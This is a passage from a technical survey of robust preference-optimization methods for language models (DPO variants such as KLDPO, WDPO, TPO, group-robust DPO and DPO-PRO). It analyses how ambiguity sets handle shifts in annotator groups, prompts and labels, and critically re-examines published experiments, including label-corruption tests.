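$$m = \frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The plain DPO margin is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so robust training multiplies every margin by the same factor. Multiplying DPO's coefficient $\beta$ by $(1+\tau)/\tau$ would give the same policy without using a ball.

The smaller margins still matter, because a language model's output probabilities depend on the size of the margin, whereas a classifier's prediction depends only on its sign. At $\tau = 1$, the margin on the running example's contested pairs falls from 2.20 to 1.10 and the deployment loss on them from 1.20 to 0.84. The pessimistic result therefore applies to DPO when developers measure the model's ranking accuracy, but not when they measure its loss.

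Real models can't set every margin freely. For such models, Hu and colleagues prove that any stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which gives badly fitted examples more influence. They accept that this can provide real robustness in regression, where training and testing use the same loss, but warn that it also makes the model very sensitive to outliers.

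### Tying the weights together

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to weights that can change independently. In their alternative, the developer sorts the training data into groups, and only the proportions of the groups may shift:

$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_g \omega_g P_g \;:\; D(\omega,\alpha)\le\rho\Big\}.$$

Here $P_g$ is the fixed distribution of group $g$, $\alpha$ gives the training proportions, and $\omega$ gives the shifted proportions. The groups can be categories of content or the times and places of data collection.

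With this set, it matters which groups the errors fall in. Suppose one model errs on 2% of group A's comparisons and 40% of group B's, while another errs on 7% of both. If group A supplies 90% of the data, the first model has the lower error rate, 5.8% against 7%, and also does better under a KL ball over comparisons. If the groups become equally large, its error rate rises to 21%, while the other model's stays at 7%.

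Hu and colleagues compared the methods on standard classification datasets, using linear models and a KL radius of 0.5. The table lists the error rate without a shift, then the worst error rate when subcategory proportions change.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | KL ball over examples | KL ball over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20newsgroups | 19.0%, 35.6% | 20.6%, 37.8% | 23.3%, 31.1% |
| Satimage | 36.4%, 62.1% | 44.2%, 66.2% | 40.7%, 50.5% |
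| Letter | 17.5%, 52.1% | 28.0%, 60.1% | 34.2%, 43.0% |
| MNIST | 13.3%, 22.6% | 13.7%, 23.2% | 17.3%, 19.9% |

The plain ball did worse than ordinary training on both measures in all four datasets. The group-based set lowered the worst case but raised the error rate when there was no shift, nearly doubling it on the Letter dataset. The test used the same groups and radius as training, so it doesn't show what happens when the developer chooses the wrong groups.

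### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh and colleagues applied the group-based set to DPO. Their set contains every mixture of the recorded groups and has no radius. Because a mixture's loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, the worst case puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, and the method trains the model to lower that group's loss.

Each training record needs the annotator's group, which the method also adds to the prompt. A training step has three parts:

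1. Draw a group $g$ in proportion to its size, then draw one of its $N_g$ comparisons from the total of $N$.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell\,N/N_g)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that comparison and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights to sum to one.
3. Take a gradient step on the comparison, multiplied by the group's new weight and by $N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for small groups being drawn less often. In the running example it is 1.1 for group A and 10 for group B. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01, the average losses are 0.3 for group A and 0.9 for group B, and the weights start equal. If the losses stayed the same for 100 steps, B's weight relative to A's would grow by a factor of about $e^{0.6} = 1.8$, giving B 65% of the weight. In practice the losses change as the model learns, and the weights keep moving until neither group has a persistently higher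 loss or one group has almost all the weight.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps the error in the worst-group loss is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ if the loss is convex, which holds when training changes only the model's last layer. In synthetic tests with two groups, they also tried weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. This weighting was closest to the robust method when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, the weighting had no effect, while the robust method lowered the worst-group loss.

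To test this on real opinions, they used survey answers from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). The most popular answer in a country became the preferred response, and another answer chosen at random became the rejected one. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a squared loss in place of DPO's logistic loss. Averaged over five runs, the robust version had a lower worst-country loss and a higher worst-country accuracy than the non-robust version. It gave more weight to the two countries on which the model had done worst before preference training.

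Keeping only each country's most popular answer removes the disagreement within that country. If 40% of Nigerians chose another answer, no mixture of the five countries would show that answer as a Nigerian opinion. Ramesh and colleagues also note that their method has little advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult, and that protecting the worst group can reduce average performance.

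### A contested pair with free group weights

When the prompt states the user's group, the model can favour one response for group A and the other for group B. A flexible model can therefore fit both groups, and Ramesh and colleagues show that the ideal policy for their robust objective is then the same as for the ordinary one. The robust objective makes a difference only if limited data or model capacity prevents a good fit to every group.

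If the model doesn't know who is asking, it must use one margin $m$ for both groups. Suppose everyone in group A prefers the first response and everyone in group B prefers the second. Their losses are $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and $\log(1+e^{m})$. The larger loss is $\log(1+e^{|m|})$, which is lowest at $m = 0$. Both groups then have a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and the worst-case weights are one half each, whatever the groups' shares in the data.

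The robust model therefore learns no preference on this pair. This protects group B, but the model loses what it could have learned about group A, which may still be the much larger group. On the contested pairs of the running example, a margin of zero gives a lower deployment loss than plain DPO only if group A makes up less than 73% of users.

The model can also favour one group on the contested pairs because that group's labels on other topics are noisier. Each group's loss includes errors that no model can avoid. Suppose 70% of each group's comparisons concern its own topics, where annotators always agree but 20% of group A's labels and 2% of group B's are wrong at random. The lowest possible losses on these topics are 0.50 for group A and 0.10 for group B. The other 30% of comparisons are contested pairs. Training equalizes the two groups' average losses, which requires a margin of 0.94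 in favour of group A on the contested pairs.

### Separate reward models for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies the worst-group idea to the older two-stage approach. It presents an impossibility result for serving diverse preferences with a single reward model. According to *MPO* (2025), the method instead fits several reward models that capture different preferences and trains the policy to maximize the lowest of their rewards.

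This policy can write responses that aren't in the dataset, so it may find a compromise. Suppose group A values two responses at 1 and −1, group B values them at −1 and 1, and both value a third response at 0.5. Choosing randomly between the first two gives each group an average of 0, while the third gives both groups 0.5. DPO trained only on comparisons of the first two has no information about the third. Whether the policy finds a good compromise depends on how accurately the reward models score responses that nobody has compared.

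Rewards from different groups' models also can't be compared directly. Adding 5 to every reward in group B's model wouldn't change its fit to the data, but it could make group A the worst-off group on every prompt. The developer has to put the reward models on a common scale before taking the minimum. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this step because they compare prediction losses instead of rewards.

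### Label-only sets

A developer may trust the prompts and response pairs but not the labels. DPO-PRO, the label-only method of Kim and colleagues, suits this case. If the model favours the first response, the worst case lowers the estimated probability $q$ that this response wins as far as the pair's chi-square ball allows:

$$\hat p = \max\big\{0,\; q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big\}.$$

The robust loss is then the DPO loss plus $(q-\hat p)\,m$. The best margin is $\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$ if $\hat p$ is above one half, but it is zero if the worst case can reach an even split. The table gives this margin for the three radii that Kim and colleagues used on general preference data.

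| Share preferring the first response | Plain DPO | $\rho = 0.008$ | $\rho = 0.03$ | $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.14 |

The method removes weak preferences and keeps strong ones. This suits random errors on close pairs, but not a large change in who the users are or what they value. The contested pairs in the running example need a radius of 1.78, about 18 times the largest in the table. A 99–1 preference needs a radius of 24 to reach an even split.

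DPO-PRO takes little compute because the formula gives the exact worst case without a search. It mainly needs a good estimate of $q$, which developers can get from several human votes, repeated queries to an AI judge or a reward model's scores. A few votes aren't enough. If four people judge a pair on which opinion splits 90–10, all four agree 66% of the time. The estimate is then 0 or 1, and the method provides no protection.

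Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 comparisons, which they labeled with a reward model. They mixed each preference probability with its reverse, giving the reverse a weight of 0.3 or 0.6. The table shows how often the same reward model scored the trained model's answer above the dataset's preferred one.

| Weight on the reversed preference | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, best of three radii |
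|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.8% | 29.4% | 32.6% |
| 0.3 | 28.2% | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| 0.6 | 21.8% | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The researchers state that DPO-PRO beat both other methods at every noise level on this measure, but both did better than DPO-PRO at 0.3. At 0.6, the reversed preference has more than half the weight, so the labels favour the worse response on average. A true 90–10 preference becomes 42–58. A method can do less damage here by learning less from the labels, so a better result at 0.6 doesn't show that it recovered the true preference.

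In a second experiment, a language model designed reward functions for allocating calls in a maternal health programme in India. An AI judge compared each pair of functions ten times to estimate $q$. Without added noise, DPO-PRO won 35% of comparisons against the functions in the training data, while plain DPO won 55%. With a reversal weight of 0.3, DPO-PRO won 64% and plain DPO 45%. DPO-PRO did much better with corrupted labels than without added noise, which suggests that something other than protection from noise affected the result.

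*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends label uncertainty from pairs to rankings of several responses. The worst-case ranking puts the responses in ascending order of the model's scores, so sorting is enough to find it. With two responses, the worst case is a label that contradicts the model. The method helped most when errors affected the top of the ranking.

### TPO's layered set

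Jian and Yang combine group and label uncertainty in TPO. Their ambiguity set has three layers, each with its own radius. The first lets the group proportions move by a chosen total variation distance. The second lets prompts move within each group, as described earlier for embeddings. The third lets a share $r$ of the labels on each response pair reverse.

Reversing a share $r$ of a pair's labels adds $r\,m$ to the loss, where $m$ is the margin for the recorded preference. If $m$ is negative, the model already disagrees with the label, and a reversal would lower the loss, so the worst case leaves the label alone. The robust loss is

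$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + r\,\max(m,0).$$

For positive $m$, the slope of this loss is $r-\sigma(-m)$. Setting it to zero gives $\sigma(-m) = r$, or

$$m = \ln\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

At $r = 0.1$, the target margin is 2.20, the margin that plain DPO learns from a 90–10 split. The label layer therefore treats a unanimous preference as if one person in ten might disagree. In the running example, 10% of the labels on contested pairs already favour group B's choice, so the penalty applies only to the other 90%. In the worst case, the share supporting group A's choice falls to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, and the best margin is 1.45.

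Suppose the dataset does record the groups, but the model must use one margin for both. The table shows how the layers combine on contested pairs.

| Group radius | Label radius | Margin for group A's choice | Loss under the training mix | Loss in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.45 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
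| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A group radius of 0.4 is just large enough to include the deployment population, because group B's share rises from 10% to 50%. The label layer isn't needed for that shift, and it weakens preferences on the pairs where everyone agrees. Because the layers have separate radii, the developer can turn off the label layer if the groups are known and the labels are reliable. If both layers are on, they can protect against the same change twice, since new annotators and reversed labels have the same effect on contested pairs.

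The layers are also independent, and the label layer treats each pair separately. Jian and Yang need this property, called rectangularity, to solve for the worst labels first, then the worst prompts and finally the worst group proportions. But it does not account for causes that affect many pairs at once. Suppose every margin is 2.20, and the model favours the longer answer on half the pairs and the shorter answer on the rest. If support for the shorter answer rises by 10 percentage points on every pair, the loss rises by 0.22 on the first half and falls by 0.22 on the second, so the average is unchanged. The label layer's worst case would instead shift the labels on every pair away from the answer the model favours. DPO-PRO's separate balls have the same limitation.

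### Sets defined by named mechanisms

One way to represent a shared cause is to define the set by the process that changes. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, illustrate this with a model that diagnoses a disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. In their simulation, doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. To represent hospitals that test more or fewer patients, they add one number to the log-odds of testing sick patients and another to the log-odds of testing healthy ones. They limit these two numbers because the worst case would otherwise be an unrealistic hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

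The same construction fits preference data, because the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model is already the log-odds that one response wins. A developer worried about changing tastes for brevity could write

$$P_\delta(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(g + \delta\,b\big), \qquad |\delta|\le 1,$$

where $g$ is the present reward gap and $b$ is $+1$ if the first response is shorter and $-1$ if it is longer. A single number then shifts preferences on every pair, much like the bounded reward changes used for drifting norms. The method can also combine mechanisms, for example by letting both the annotator mix and the taste for brevity change.

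Thams and colleagues use their sets to evaluate finished models, not to train them. For small changes, they approximate the loss with a quadratic function of $\delta$ and estimate its coefficients from the training distribution. In a similar calculation for the contested pairs, the loss of the plain DPO model rises from 0.33 to 1.20 when the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0, and the quadratic approximation puts the new loss at 1.14.

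In the main experiment, a classifier predicted gender from artificial face images, and the set allowed 31 changes in how attributes such as baldness and lipstick occur together. The worst shift the quadratic method found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. The result also shows which changes were responsible. For example, the share of older women who are bald rose from 5% to 11%. A developer can judge whether such a change is plausible, which is much harder with a list of 10,000 new weights.

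In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) let the user choose variables whose distribution stays fixed, then find the worst subpopulation of a chosen size. In the running example, a developer who had recorded the annotators' groups could hold the prompts and response pairs fixed and let only the annotators change. Keeping the worst 20% of the population would raise group B's share from 10% to 50%, but contested pairs would stay at 30%, unlike in a KL ball over comparisons. Thams and colleagues object that a realistic subpopulation size is hard to choose. In their testing example, any size below 27% allows the absurd hospital.

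Neither approach can provide evidence about situations missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that data from an emergency department can't show how a model will perform in intensive care, where different events occur. Thams and colleagues warn that if the developer specifies the wrong changes, the worst-case loss will look better than it should.

### Wrong, missing and small groups

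Groups unrelated to preferences provide no protection. If a developer sorts annotators by birth month, group A's choice wins about 90% of the contested comparisons in every birth-month group. Every mixture of these groups is then almost the same as the training data, and robust training returns the plain DPO margin of 2.20.

Partly informative groups can help even when their mixtures don't include the deployment population. In the earlier example with age groups, no mixture reaches the 50–50 split in deployment. But the older annotators, 70% of whom share group A's preferences, have the higher loss. Worst-group training therefore sets the margin to 0.85, which minimizes their loss. This reduces the deployment loss on contested pairs from 1.20 to 0.78.

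The set contains only mixtures of the recorded groups' distributions, so it can't represent a group that supplied no data. If group B is missing, the worst recorded loss falls towards zero as the model becomes more confident in group A's choices, while group B's loss on contested pairs keeps growing. The set also excludes changes in what a recorded group prefers. Jian and Yang's label layer addresses this by allowing preferences to change within each group, although it doesn't identify which preferences will change. Dong likewise notes that, for robust DPO in general, robustness to the shifts a set represents is not universal alignment.

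Developers often have to infer the groups. Jian and Yang sorted their experimental data into six clusters by the embeddings of prompts and responses. Such clusters separate kinds of text. If two groups of annotators judged the same kinds of pairs, as groups A and B did, both would be spread across all the clusters, so changing the cluster weights would not change the balance between the two groups.

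With many narrow groups, one is more likely to match a real difference, but each has less data. Suppose a developer divides the 10,000 comparisons at random into 100 groups. Each would contain on average about three comparisons won by group B's choice, but by chance the group with the most would contain about eight and have roughly twice the average loss under plain DPO. Worst-group training would concentrate on that group's 100 comparisons, although nothing distinguishes the people who made them.

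Jian and Yang's error bound for TPO shrinks like $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group, so halving the bound requires 16 times as much data from that group. In the running example, the smallest group has 1,000 comparisons. Collecting another 10,000 from group A would not change this part of the bound.

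## What the experiments show about which shifts are covered

A robust method may beat DPO under a shift because its ambiguity set contains the shift, or because it regularizes training, which prevents overfitting and can help under many shifts, or without any shift. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know which factor changed, whether the set contained the change, and how the methods compare when nothing changes. Published papers rarely report all three, but we can often infer what is missing from the experimental design.

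### Mixtures of fear and anger

Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue short openings taken from emotional texts. A classifier scored each continuation for anger and fear, and the reward combined the two scores:

$$r_\alpha = \alpha\, r_{\text{anger}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{fear}}.$$

The training preferences used $\alpha = 0.1$, so they mostly rewarded fear. The evaluation used other values of $\alpha$. DPO did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the weight moved to anger. WDPO and KLDPO were more stable and did better than DPO under the shift. A second version, which multiplied powers of the two scores, gave the same pattern.

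This is a conditional preference shift, because the prompts stay the same and the criterion changes. The researchers did not measure its size, but the $d^2/8$ bound gives an upper limit. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so moving $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 changes any reward gap by at most 1.8. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, a KL ball of radius 0.41 nats around the population contains every test mixture, and a ball of radius 0.08 nats contains the even mixture.

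The limit is low because such small rewards produce nearly random labels. A continuation that scores 1 for fear beats one that scores 0 only 71% of the time if their anger scores are equal. The paper's main text describes Bradley-Terry labels, but its appendix could also mean that the continuation with the higher score always won. In that case, changing $\alpha$ would completely reverse some preferences, and no KL ball would contain the shift.

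The evaluation also differs from the robust objective because it measures the reward of new texts that the model writes, while the objective concerns the loss on comparisons. For a given model, the average reward plotted against $\alpha$ is a straight line determined by the model's average anger and fear scores. A model that has learned less about the training preference can have a flatter line without robust training.

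Suppose the starting model averages 0.2 for fear and 0.3 for anger, and DPO moves these scores to 0.8 and 0.1. A model stopped halfway would average 0.5 and 0.2. At $\alpha = 0.1$, DPO earns 0.73 and the halfway model 0.47. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the halfway model earns more, 0.23 compared with 0.17 for DPO. The published pattern is therefore consistent with coverage, but early stopping could also produce it.

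### Objectives left out of training

For a larger test, Xu and colleagues used ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 separate scores for qualities such as honesty and verbosity. They trained 1-billion-parameter LLaMA models on preferences from an equal mixture of two scores, using three different pairs. They evaluated every model on five scores, and WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five for each training pair.

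One pair was correctness and helpfulness, which are both among the five evaluation scores. A model with higher averages on both also has a higher average on their equal mixture, the mixture that the training preferences rewarded. The robust methods therefore also did better without any preference shift, so coverage of a shift can't explain that part of the gain.

Overfitting is a possible cause. All these models trained for four epochs, or passes through the data, but in the leaderboard experiment, which used the same base model, the researchers judged two epochs to be the best stopping point for DPO.

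### Leaderboard scores

The leaderboard experiment has no defined preference shift, because it involves no deployment preferences whose distance from the training preferences could be measured. Xu and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt, paired the responses that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest, and trained on those pairs. They then ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tests whether models answer questions correctly and follow instructions.

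Jian and Yang ran the same six tests on the same 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but with different preference data and training settings. The table gives scores as percentages.

| Test | DPO, Xu and colleagues | KLDPO at $\tau = 0.005$, Xu and colleagues | DPO, Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 62 | 72 | 75.4 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 50 | 51 | 51.1 |
| Difficult mathematics (MATH) | 3 | 24 | 19.5 |
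| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29 | 29 | 30.0 |
| Reasoning about stories (MuSR) | 44 | 34 | 38.0 |
| Professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 33 | 37 | 36.8 |

KLDPO's largest gain is in mathematics, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 3% with DPO and 24% with KLDPO. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 8% with DPO, which suggests that the DPO run damaged the larger model's ability to solve the problems or to present answers in the required format. Jian and Yang's DPO model scored 19.5%, so a large part of KLDPO's gain may come from the weak baseline.

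KLDPO also lost ten points on reasoning about stories. Its accuracy fell from 40% to 26% on questions about where objects are, and from 35% to 24% on assigning people to teams.

Early stopping accounts for some of the gains with the 1-billion-parameter model. Stopping DPO after two epochs instead of six raised its score from 33% to 35% on mixed reasoning and from 6% to 8% on mathematics, while WDPO reached 36% and 9%. Early stopping did not help on instruction following, where DPO scored 48% however long it trained and KLDPO scored up to 56%.

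### Testing TPO one shift at a time

Jian and Yang built a benchmark that changes one factor at a time, again using fear and anger. Its groups are the six embedding clusters mentioned earlier, not populations of annotators.

The group shift changed the groups' shares from 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% in training to equal shares. The prompt shift replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym, using a list of six words. The preference shift changed the weight on anger from 0.2 to 0.8.

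The next table shows the worst-group accuracy of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, in per cent and averaged over three runs. Worst-group accuracy is the share of preferences the model ranks correctly in the group where it does worst.

| Method | No shift | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| WDPO | 84.1 | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.5 |
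| TPO, group component only | 77.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| TPO, prompt component only | 83.8 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 |
| TPO, preference component only | 78.3 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 80.0 |
| TPO, all three | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.3 |

The prompt component is the best single component in every column. It beats the group component by 3.6 points under group shift and the preference component by 3.0 points under preference shift. Its largest gain over DPO, 6.0 points, comes with no shift. These results suggest that coverage doesn't explain the gains, because if it did, each component should help most against its own kind of shift. Some of the differences are uncertain, since the standard deviation between runs is often between one and two points and sometimes higher.

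Worst-group accuracy is also a poor measure of the group shift. Changing the groups' shares doesn't change the accuracy within each group, so the worst group's accuracy should stay the same apart from sampling error. WDPO's fall from 84.1% to 78.9% must have another cause, such as the small number of test examples from the rarest group. Average accuracy depends on the shares, and under group shift it was 81.8% for DPO, 82.8–83.0% for each component alone and 84.6% for all three together.

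### Whether TPO's sets contained the shifts

The group shift lies outside the group layer of TPO's set. Moving from the training shares to equal shares requires a total variation radius of 0.32, but the largest radius Jian and Yang tried was 0.2. The shift's KL divergence is also 0.32 nats.

The preference layer doesn't contain the preference shift either. In each training pair, the continuation with the higher reward is always labeled as preferred, so reversing a preference means moving all of that pair's label probability to the other continuation. This requires a label radius of 1, but the largest radius tried was again 0.2. The preference test may also change which responses are compared, since the benchmark pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight continuations.

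The preference shift seems to have been mild, since DPO's average accuracy fell only from 86.9% to 82.9%. Reversing about 5% of the labels would cause this fall if the test pairs stayed the same and DPO's errors were unrelated to which preferences changed.

For prompts, whether the set contained the shift depends on how far a synonym moves the embeddings, which Jian and Yang do not report. The algorithm hardly searches the set in any case. It takes a single gradient step from the original prompt, with a step size of 0.001:

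$$\delta = 0.001\,\nabla_h \ell.$$

At the largest prompt radius tried, 0.01, the perturbation can be up to 0.14 long, but the step reaches that limit only if the gradient norm exceeds 141. For small steps, training on the perturbed prompt is almost the same as adding a small multiple of $\|\nabla_h\ell\|^2$ to the loss. WDPO as implemented adds the same kind of penalty, but applies it to the responses as well. This may be why the prompt component and WDPO produce similar gains.

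Jian and Yang chose the radii by average accuracy on validation data with the same groups, prompts and preferences as the training data. Developers commonly set a regularizer's strength this way. A radius chosen this way reflects what works without a shift and is not an estimate of how large a shift will be.

### Different results for different models

The LLaMA results provide less support for the robust methods. With the 1-billion-parameter model, worst-group accuracy under group shift was 80.9% for WDPO, 83.4% for both DPO and TPO's group component, and 83.5% for full TPO. Under preference shift, it was 79.7% for WDPO, 81.4% for DPO and 81.3% for full TPO.

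Average accuracy rose for all four models that Jian and Yang tested. The table shows TPO's gain over DPO in percentage points. The last column averages the gains on the group, prompt and preference shifts and on a test that combines all three.

| Model | Gain without a shift | Average gain under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 1.1 | 4.0 |
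| LLaMA, 1 billion | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| LLaMA, 3 billion | 5.3 | 5.2 |

The Qwen models gained mainly under shift, as expected if the method protects against shifts, whereas the LLaMA models gained as much or more without a shift. The Qwen results are the best evidence in this benchmark for protection against shifts, but they don't show coverage, because the group and preference shifts were outside their layers of the set.

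### Poisoned labels

Jian and Yang also reversed 10–40% of the training labels and tested on clean ones. For this experiment they used only TPO's label layer, with a radius of at most 0.2.

When the reversals were random, rDPO did best, as expected from a method designed for them. TPO generally beat DPO and was close to Dr. DPO. A second attack reversed the pairs with the largest reward differences. Dr. DPO did well at low poisoning rates, but TPO beat every other method at higher rates.

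Correcting a reversed pair again requires a label radius of 1, so TPO's set around the recorded labels never contained the clean dataset. But TPO's label layer discourages large margins, which Jian and Yang suggest limits overconfidence in wrong labels. This regularization can help even when the correct labels lie outside the set.

### Robust balls with a different loss

Sahu and Wells applied Wasserstein, KL and chi-square balls to REBEL, a training method that doesn't use preference labels. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ writes two responses to a prompt, and a fixed reward function $r$ scores them. Training then minimizes

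$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is a scaling constant. The difference in log-ratios has the same form as the DPO margin, but it is fitted to a difference in rewards.

In their algorithms, a data point consists of a prompt and two responses. The balls can therefore represent new prompts and responses but not a new reward function. Sahu and Wells repeated the fear and anger test, in which the reward function changes. The robust versions of REBEL still kept a higher reward than plain REBEL as the mixture moved away from 0.1, and the chi-square version was the most stable. Coverage can't explain this result, because the balls exclude the shift at every radius. WDPO and KLDPO also improved on DPO in this rerun, but only modestly.

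In another experiment, Sahu and Wells trained on HelpSteer2 prompts with ArmoRM scores and tested on human preferences from HH-RLHF. A model wins a test pair if training raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other response. The table gives win rates for the 1-billion-parameter model in per cent, with reported uncertainties of 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

| Ball | With DPO's loss | With REBEL's loss |
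|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 73.8 |
| Wasserstein | 73.5 | 76.1 |
| KL | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Chi-square | not tested | 77.3 |

The chi-square version is 5.2 points ahead of DPO, but 1.7 of those points come from REBEL's loss rather than the ball. KLDPO did slightly better than plain REBEL, both here and with the 8-billion-parameter model, although Sahu and Wells say that every REBEL version beat every DPO version.

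The prompts, the responses and the source of the preferences all changed between training and testing, so no KL or chi-square ball around the training data contains this shift. Without the same comparison on unshifted HelpSteer2 pairs, we can't tell how much of the gain depends on the shift.

### Coverage or regularization

The evidence suggests that much of the gain comes from regularization. Robust methods often outperform non-robust ones even without a shift, TPO's components don't match the shifts they help with, and several methods improve results under shifts outside their uncertainty sets.

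Jian and Yang also trained the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model with four methods on the same data. The average leaderboard scores were 28.95% for Dr. DPO, 28.77% for TPO, 28.30% for DPO and 28.00% for WDPO. Dr. DPO trains on the best case in a KL ball, so protection against a worst case can't explain why it came first. The differences are small, and WDPO scored below DPO, though it had outperformed DPO in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

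Regularization can make a model more useful under a shift. But if the gain comes from regularization, a developer can't assume that enlarging the ball to contain a larger shift will protect against that shift.

A better experiment would include DPO with several values of $\beta$ and several stopping points. For a flexible model, exact training against a KL ball has the same effect as raising $\beta$, so DPO with a well-chosen $\beta$ is the natural baseline. The experiments described here used the same $\beta$ for DPO as for the robust versions.

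The experimenters should also calculate the distance to each test distribution and include a shift of similar size that falls outside the set. If coverage matters, the method should help more with the shift inside the set than with the one outside it, and the advantage should grow with the size of the shift. If the method helps about equally with both, regularization is the simpler explanation.

### What changes in real shifts

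All these experiments use shifts that researchers constructed, or differences between existing datasets. Real shifts in other fields suggest that changes in the outcomes for given inputs deserve the most attention. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used 86,000 model configurations to study natural shifts in five tabular datasets, such as when a model that predicts income from census records in one US state is used in another. They found that changes in the outcomes for given inputs were the most common kind of shift, although existing benchmarks had mostly concentrated on changes in the inputs.

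Tables with a few dozen columns often leave out causes of the outcome, such as local prices. When an omitted cause changes, outcomes change for people with the same recorded inputs. Preference data usually leaves out the annotator, so a change of annotators similarly changes the labels for the same prompts and responses. But text records far more detail than a table, so the study doesn't establish how common each kind of shift is in preference data.

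### Splitting a drop in performance

A team can measure how much each kind of change contributes. Let $R_{\text{train}}(x)$ be the model's expected loss on an input $x$, meaning a prompt with two responses, under the training preferences. Let $R_{\text{dep}}(x)$ be the same under the deployment preferences. Any distribution $S$ of inputs then splits the increase in loss into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_{\text{train}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[R_{\text{train}}]}_{\text{inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_{\text{dep}}-R_{\text{train}}]}_{\text{preferences}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{dep}}[R_{\text{dep}}]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_{\text{dep}}]}_{\text{inputs}}.$$

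*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) builds $S$ from inputs that are common in both training and deployment, because preferences on an input can be compared only if both datasets provide evidence about it.

Suppose half the users in the running example belong to group B and contested pairs grow from 30% to 60% of the traffic. With a DPO margin of 2.20 on contested pairs and 4 on the rest, the average loss rises from 0.11 to 0.73. The split depends on the share of contested pairs in $S$.

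| Inputs on which preferences are compared | Due to inputs | Due to preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Training mix, 30% contested | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Shared mix, 44% contested | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Deployment mix, 60% contested | 0.09 | 0.53 |

The two changes make each other worse, so there is no single correct way to divide their combined effect between them. A team should report which inputs it used or give results for several choices. Changed preferences matter in all three rows, so a set that allows only the prompts to vary would miss a substantial part of the problem.

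To estimate the terms for a shared mix, the team needs a sample of deployment comparisons labeled by real users. It can train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs, then use the classifier's probabilities to weight both samples towards inputs that could plausibly come from either one. The weighted average losses estimate $\mathbb{E}_S[R_{\text{train}}]$ and $\mathbb{E}_S[R_{\text{dep}}]$. One label per pair is enough because the method only needs averages over many pairs. The method fails for inputs with no similar training examples, such as those in a new language.

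Preference data also allows a more direct test, in which deployment users and the original annotator pool each relabel a random sample of the training pairs. The original pool is needed as a baseline because annotators disagree even without a shift. If only the annotators change in the running example, deployment users would contradict the recorded label on 15.0% of pairs and the original pool on 5.4%. With 400 pairs for each group, the difference of 9.6 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 4 points.

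The team can then have both groups judge pairs of the current model's responses to a sample of deployment prompts. Comparing the two groups' labels shows whether their preferences also differ on new material. To measure the effect of the new inputs, the team can compare the trained model's loss on old and new pairs labelled by the same group. If the team records who gave each label, it can also check whether the disagreements come from certain people, certain topics or both, and then choose which of these the ambiguity set should allow to vary.
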